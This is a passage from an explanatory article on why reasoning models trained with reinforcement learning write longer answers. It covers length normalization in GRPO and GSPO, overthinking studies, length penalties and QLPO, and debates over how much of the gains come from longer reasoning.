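DeepSeek remarks that PPO may hold length down by applying that penalty to drift at every token. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, as in the 32-billion-parameter run, and a hypothetical average drift of 0.1 per token, a 10,000-token answer would lose 1 point in total, enough to cancel the reward for a correct result. A 1,000-token answer would lose only 0.1. Guo and colleagues compare PPO with GRPO on MATH, but they report performance and not length, so their comparison doesn't test the remark.

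GRPO's lack of this restraint could have let R1-Zero's answers grow further, but something else must have caused the growth. Liu and colleagues' GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs used no drift penalty of any kind, and length rose in both.

Reward itself can make responses longer, as the Sea AI Lab team had shown in its February pilot study. Liu, Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if a program could not read it, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in the right format, which suppressed long wrong answers and reduced the average length. It then began to solve more puzzles by making more attempts within one answer, and its correct answers grew longer.

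Length normalization favours short correct answers, so it can't easily explain why correct answers got longer. The average response length also rose because the model added wordy reflection that did not help.

### When the same division shortens answers

Later work has found that length normalization can also push a model toward shorter answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that measures how much the model has changed over whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO still averages within each answer, but its clipping removes whole answers from an update. With the clipping limits developers commonly use, it removes more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

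The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by the answer's length to cancel the division. With LUSPO, average answer length on validation questions rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8% to 14.7% for the 7B model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the 30B model.

Liu, Yin and colleagues call the same bias "not very significant" in GRPO, arguing that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They did not test this by removing the division from GRPO. Their other experiments show that the division alone does not determine whether answers grow or shrink. When only the loss function changed, a vision-language model's answers lengthened under GRPO and shortened under GSPO, although both divide by length. Training data also mattered under GSPO,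 where the model's answers shrank when it trained on one set of mostly visual questions and grew when the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning.

Length normalization could push strongly towards shorter object lists in *Falcon Perception-HD*, because a complete list for a crowded image can take more than 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one may be a tenth as long. The developers therefore divided the loss by a constant instead of by response length, as in Dr. GRPO, but kept the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 21.5 points out of 100 on images with more than 300 objects, compared with 1.5 points on images with two or fewer. Those gains come from the whole training stage, so they do not measure what the new divisor contributed.

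## Overthinking: when added length stops helping

Overthinking means generating tokens that do not raise the chance of a correct answer, or that lower it. Length bias concerns why training produced the tokens, so knowing why R1-Zero's answers grew longer does not settle whether the extra tokens were useful. A model trained with an unbiased formula can still overthink, since a reward for correctness alone does not penalize checking the same result five times, and a biased formula may add tokens that help.

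In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open reasoning models released in 2025. The models answered about 36% of questions correctly with no reasoning and about 72% with their full reasoning. But by the researchers' measure, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked.

### Where the term comes from

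*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of overthinking in reasoning models, a month before R1-Zero's release. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 within 39 tokens and then wrote 12 more solutions, using 901 tokens in total.

The researchers used another language model to split each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. Among responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. A later version of the paper added DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1-Zero with extra stages of training. On MATH, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions for the easiest problems and 3.9 for the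 hardest, although the hard problems took more tokens.

In these figures, Chen and colleagues count every token after the first correct answer as inefficient, including tokens that check that answer. This method requires knowing the correct answer, which the model does not have while it generates a response. Checking may also catch errors on other questions.

### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

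Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey. The explanation that Liu and colleagues suggested for R1-Zero, that hard questions draw both longer answers and more wrong ones, would produce this pattern even if length did no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

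| Questions | Tokens in every answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 9,000 | 30 | 70 |

The right answers average 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones 8,000, even though right and wrong answers to the same kind of question are equally long. Length could even be helping. If cutting the hard answers to 1,000 tokens would leave only 10 of them right, the longer reasoning adds 20 correct answers.

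Comparing long and short answers to the same question removes this problem, but an attempt may still run long because it has already gone wrong and the model is searching for the error. In that case, the failure causes the extra length. Setting a token budget or cutting the reasoning off partway changes the length directly, but a model forced to stop mid-argument may do worse than one that planned a short answer. Training a model to write shorter answers lets it adapt, though it changes the model as well as the length.

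### What long reasoning buys

DeepSeek bases its case that length helps partly on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. Guo and colleagues report that R1 solved 61.8% of them, using 8,793 thinking tokens on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek's graph of this trend counts the tokens R1 generated to reach correct answers, so long failed attempts do not explain it. The graph does not show whether R1 could have solved the hardest problems with fewer tokens.

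The comparison with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of length, because the two models also differ in their data and training. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer match because it shares R1's base model. It solved 39.2% of AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8%. But R1's later training could have made each token more useful as well as making responses longer.

Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o more tokens by sampling 16 answers to each competition problem and taking the most common result. This barely raised the score, though it used more tokens in total than R1 did. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues point out that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model can correct earlier steps within a single long chain of thought. Their result rules out the number of tokens alone as the explanation for R1's lead,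 but R1's better training could still explain it.

### Cutting the same reasoning at many points

Guan and colleagues avoid the difference between models by stopping each model at different points in its own reasoning. For each of 963 questions, each model wrote 16 chains of thought. The researchers cut every chain roughly every 256 tokens and had the model write 16 final answers from each cut. The peak is the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

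| Questions | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Reasoning tokens after the peak | Fall in accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |

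The gain from reasoning may look larger than it is, because a model that always reasons first can be unusually bad at answering without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 0.6% of the AIME problems with no reasoning and 75.6% with full reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers went from 21.5% to 48.3% under the same conditions.

The fall after the peak is also partly an artifact. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% at each of 32 cuts. With only 16 answers per cut, the best of the 32 scores will be about 75% by luck, and the chain will seem to lose 25 points afterwards. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the average fall using only four answers per cut, it was 11.1 points, compared with 9.0 using all 16. More answers would probably shrink it further.

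The share of tokens after the peak has a different weakness. If a model never solves a question, every cut scores zero, so the earliest peak is at the start and all of the reasoning counts as overthinking. Those tokens did not help, but that could only be known afterward.

A perfect rule that chose the best point to stop each reasoning chain would match the accuracy of full reasoning using 14.2% of the tokens. If it had to set one token limit per question, it would need 35.0%. Both figures assume the scores are known beforehand, and the practical stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested did less well.

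### Long and short answers to one question

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy varies with the length of its reasoning even when the question stays the same. In 50 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, its accuracy on many problems first rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls. Multiplication shows a similar pattern for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With smaller numbers, R1 succeeds regardless of reasoning length, and with numbers of more than 12 digits it almost always fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes a "sweet spot" in R1's reasoning length and a tendency to revisit earlier ways of framing a problem.

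Longer reasoning could cause that fall if R1 finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it and settles on another. But R1 may also start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case stopping earlier would save tokens but the answer would still be wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* summarizes 2025 results from Wang and colleagues, who describe a third possibility, underthinking, in which a model abandons lines of reasoning too early. In their tests, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched approach 418% more often. A model that does this might do better by staying with one approach for longer.

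The best length also seems to depend on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports a finding by Wu and colleagues (2026) that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. If this also holds during training, the best length for a given question may have been falling while R1-Zero's answers grew. However, the base model's short answers could have been well below the best length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also tests self-reflection by comparing answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues used eight answers per question to find questions that prompted self-reflection, then sampled 100 answers to each of those. If reflection made no difference, the reflective answers would by chance be no more accurate on about half of the questions, which is close to what they found. But a model probably reflects more often after making a mistake. Even if reflection corrected half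 of the attempts that had gone wrong, those attempts could still be less accurate on average than the ones that had no mistake to correct.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. In one set, the model is told that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. The researchers varied reasoning length by asking the model to use different token budgets and, separately, by sampling five answers per question with no budget and ranking them by length.

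The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both tests. With five distracting statements, R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but requesting a larger reasoning budget did not produce the same drop. The distracting statements may therefore have caused both R1's longest answers and their errors. For Opus 4, the extra reasoning itself seems to have lowered accuracy. The models followed the requested budgets only loosely, which makes the budget test less sensitive.

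Gema and colleagues designed their questions to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates wasted tokens from harmful ones by tracking how a model's answer changes between right and wrong as its reasoning continues.

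### Training for shorter answers

If training shortens a model's answers without lowering accuracy, the model did not need all of its earlier tokens. Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers without lowering accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own answers with redundant solutions removed, and the model then used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH with no loss of accuracy.

A length penalty works more directly, by making long answers earn less reward. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used one in training its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025. The table shows a simple hypothetical version, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens:

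| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +0.95 |
| Right | 1,000 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +0.95 |
| Right | 8,000 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.2 | −1.38 |

The long right answer now has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to length penalties in *QLPO*. The damage is limited here, because the model can also solve the question in 1,000 tokens. But if a harder question takes 12,000 tokens to solve, a right answer earns −0.2 while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns −0.1, and training favours the wrong one. A smaller penalty would avoid this but would also do less to shorten answers.

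QLPO, their alternative, leaves the reward alone and changes which answers the model learns from. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training keeps eight, with about the same proportion of right and wrong answers as before. Among the right answers it keeps more of the short ones, and among the wrong answers more of the long ones. In a group with both kinds, every right answer still has a positive advantage. On AIME 2024, accuracy and average length were:

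| Model | Before this training | After GRPO | After QLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 38.8%, 9,978 tokens | 40.8%, 9,674 tokens | 40.8%, 6,285 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7%, 13,144 tokens | 57.1%, 12,237 tokens | 57.9%, 9,223 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.5%, 4,798 tokens | 5.0%, 4,982 tokens | 5.0%, 2,437 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7%, 2,909 tokens | 28.3%, 1,880 tokens | 29.1%, 1,446 tokens |
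| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.3%, 14,167 tokens | 83.3%, 13,355 tokens | 82.1%, 9,692 tokens |

QLPO's answers were 23% to 51% shorter than GRPO's, with accuracy within about one point, though QLPO had the advantage of choosing from twice as many sampled answers. In the GRPO column, Qwen2.5-32B more than tripled its accuracy while its answers became a third shorter. This matters for R1-Zero because it shows that reinforcement learning can bring large gains without longer answers, at least when a model starts out writing more than it needs.

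The GRPO runs in this comparison divided the loss by the group's total tokens instead of each answer's length. DeepScaleR-1.5B's answers to another set of olympiad problems still grew from 9,265 to 17,138 tokens under GRPO, while accuracy rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. QLPO reached 50.0% with 6,621 tokens, so most of the added length was not needed for the gain.

### How much of the gain comes from length

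In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves language models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer answers. The supporting figures come from an essay he published earlier that month. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one.

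Sonnet 3.7's accuracy rises with the number of tokens it uses. Ord extended that trend down to the older model's answer length, to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with equally short answers. The difference between this estimate and the older model's score is the gain at a fixed length. Ord attributes the rest to longer answers:

| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
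|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest grade | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long, so the larger gain depends on both the training and the longer reasoning. These shares therefore do not mean that longer answers alone would have produced the gains. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. Ord's estimate is higher because it also counts the extra length of Sonnet 3.7's answers with thinking turned off, which were about twice as long as the older model's.

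Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match the benefit of using 100 times as much for answering. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought but doubts this ratio. The ratio rests mostly on an OpenAI chart with few data points and no numbers on its computing axis, and better training algorithms could change it.

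Epoch AI also shows that the number of tokens needed for a given level of accuracy can fall quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December for a similar score.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection to Ord. A model may use more tokens because it takes on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do. On this view, longer answers explain a gain only if the model's cost rises relative to the human cost of the same task. The distinction matters less for R1-Zero, because its answers grew longer on questions from the same training set.
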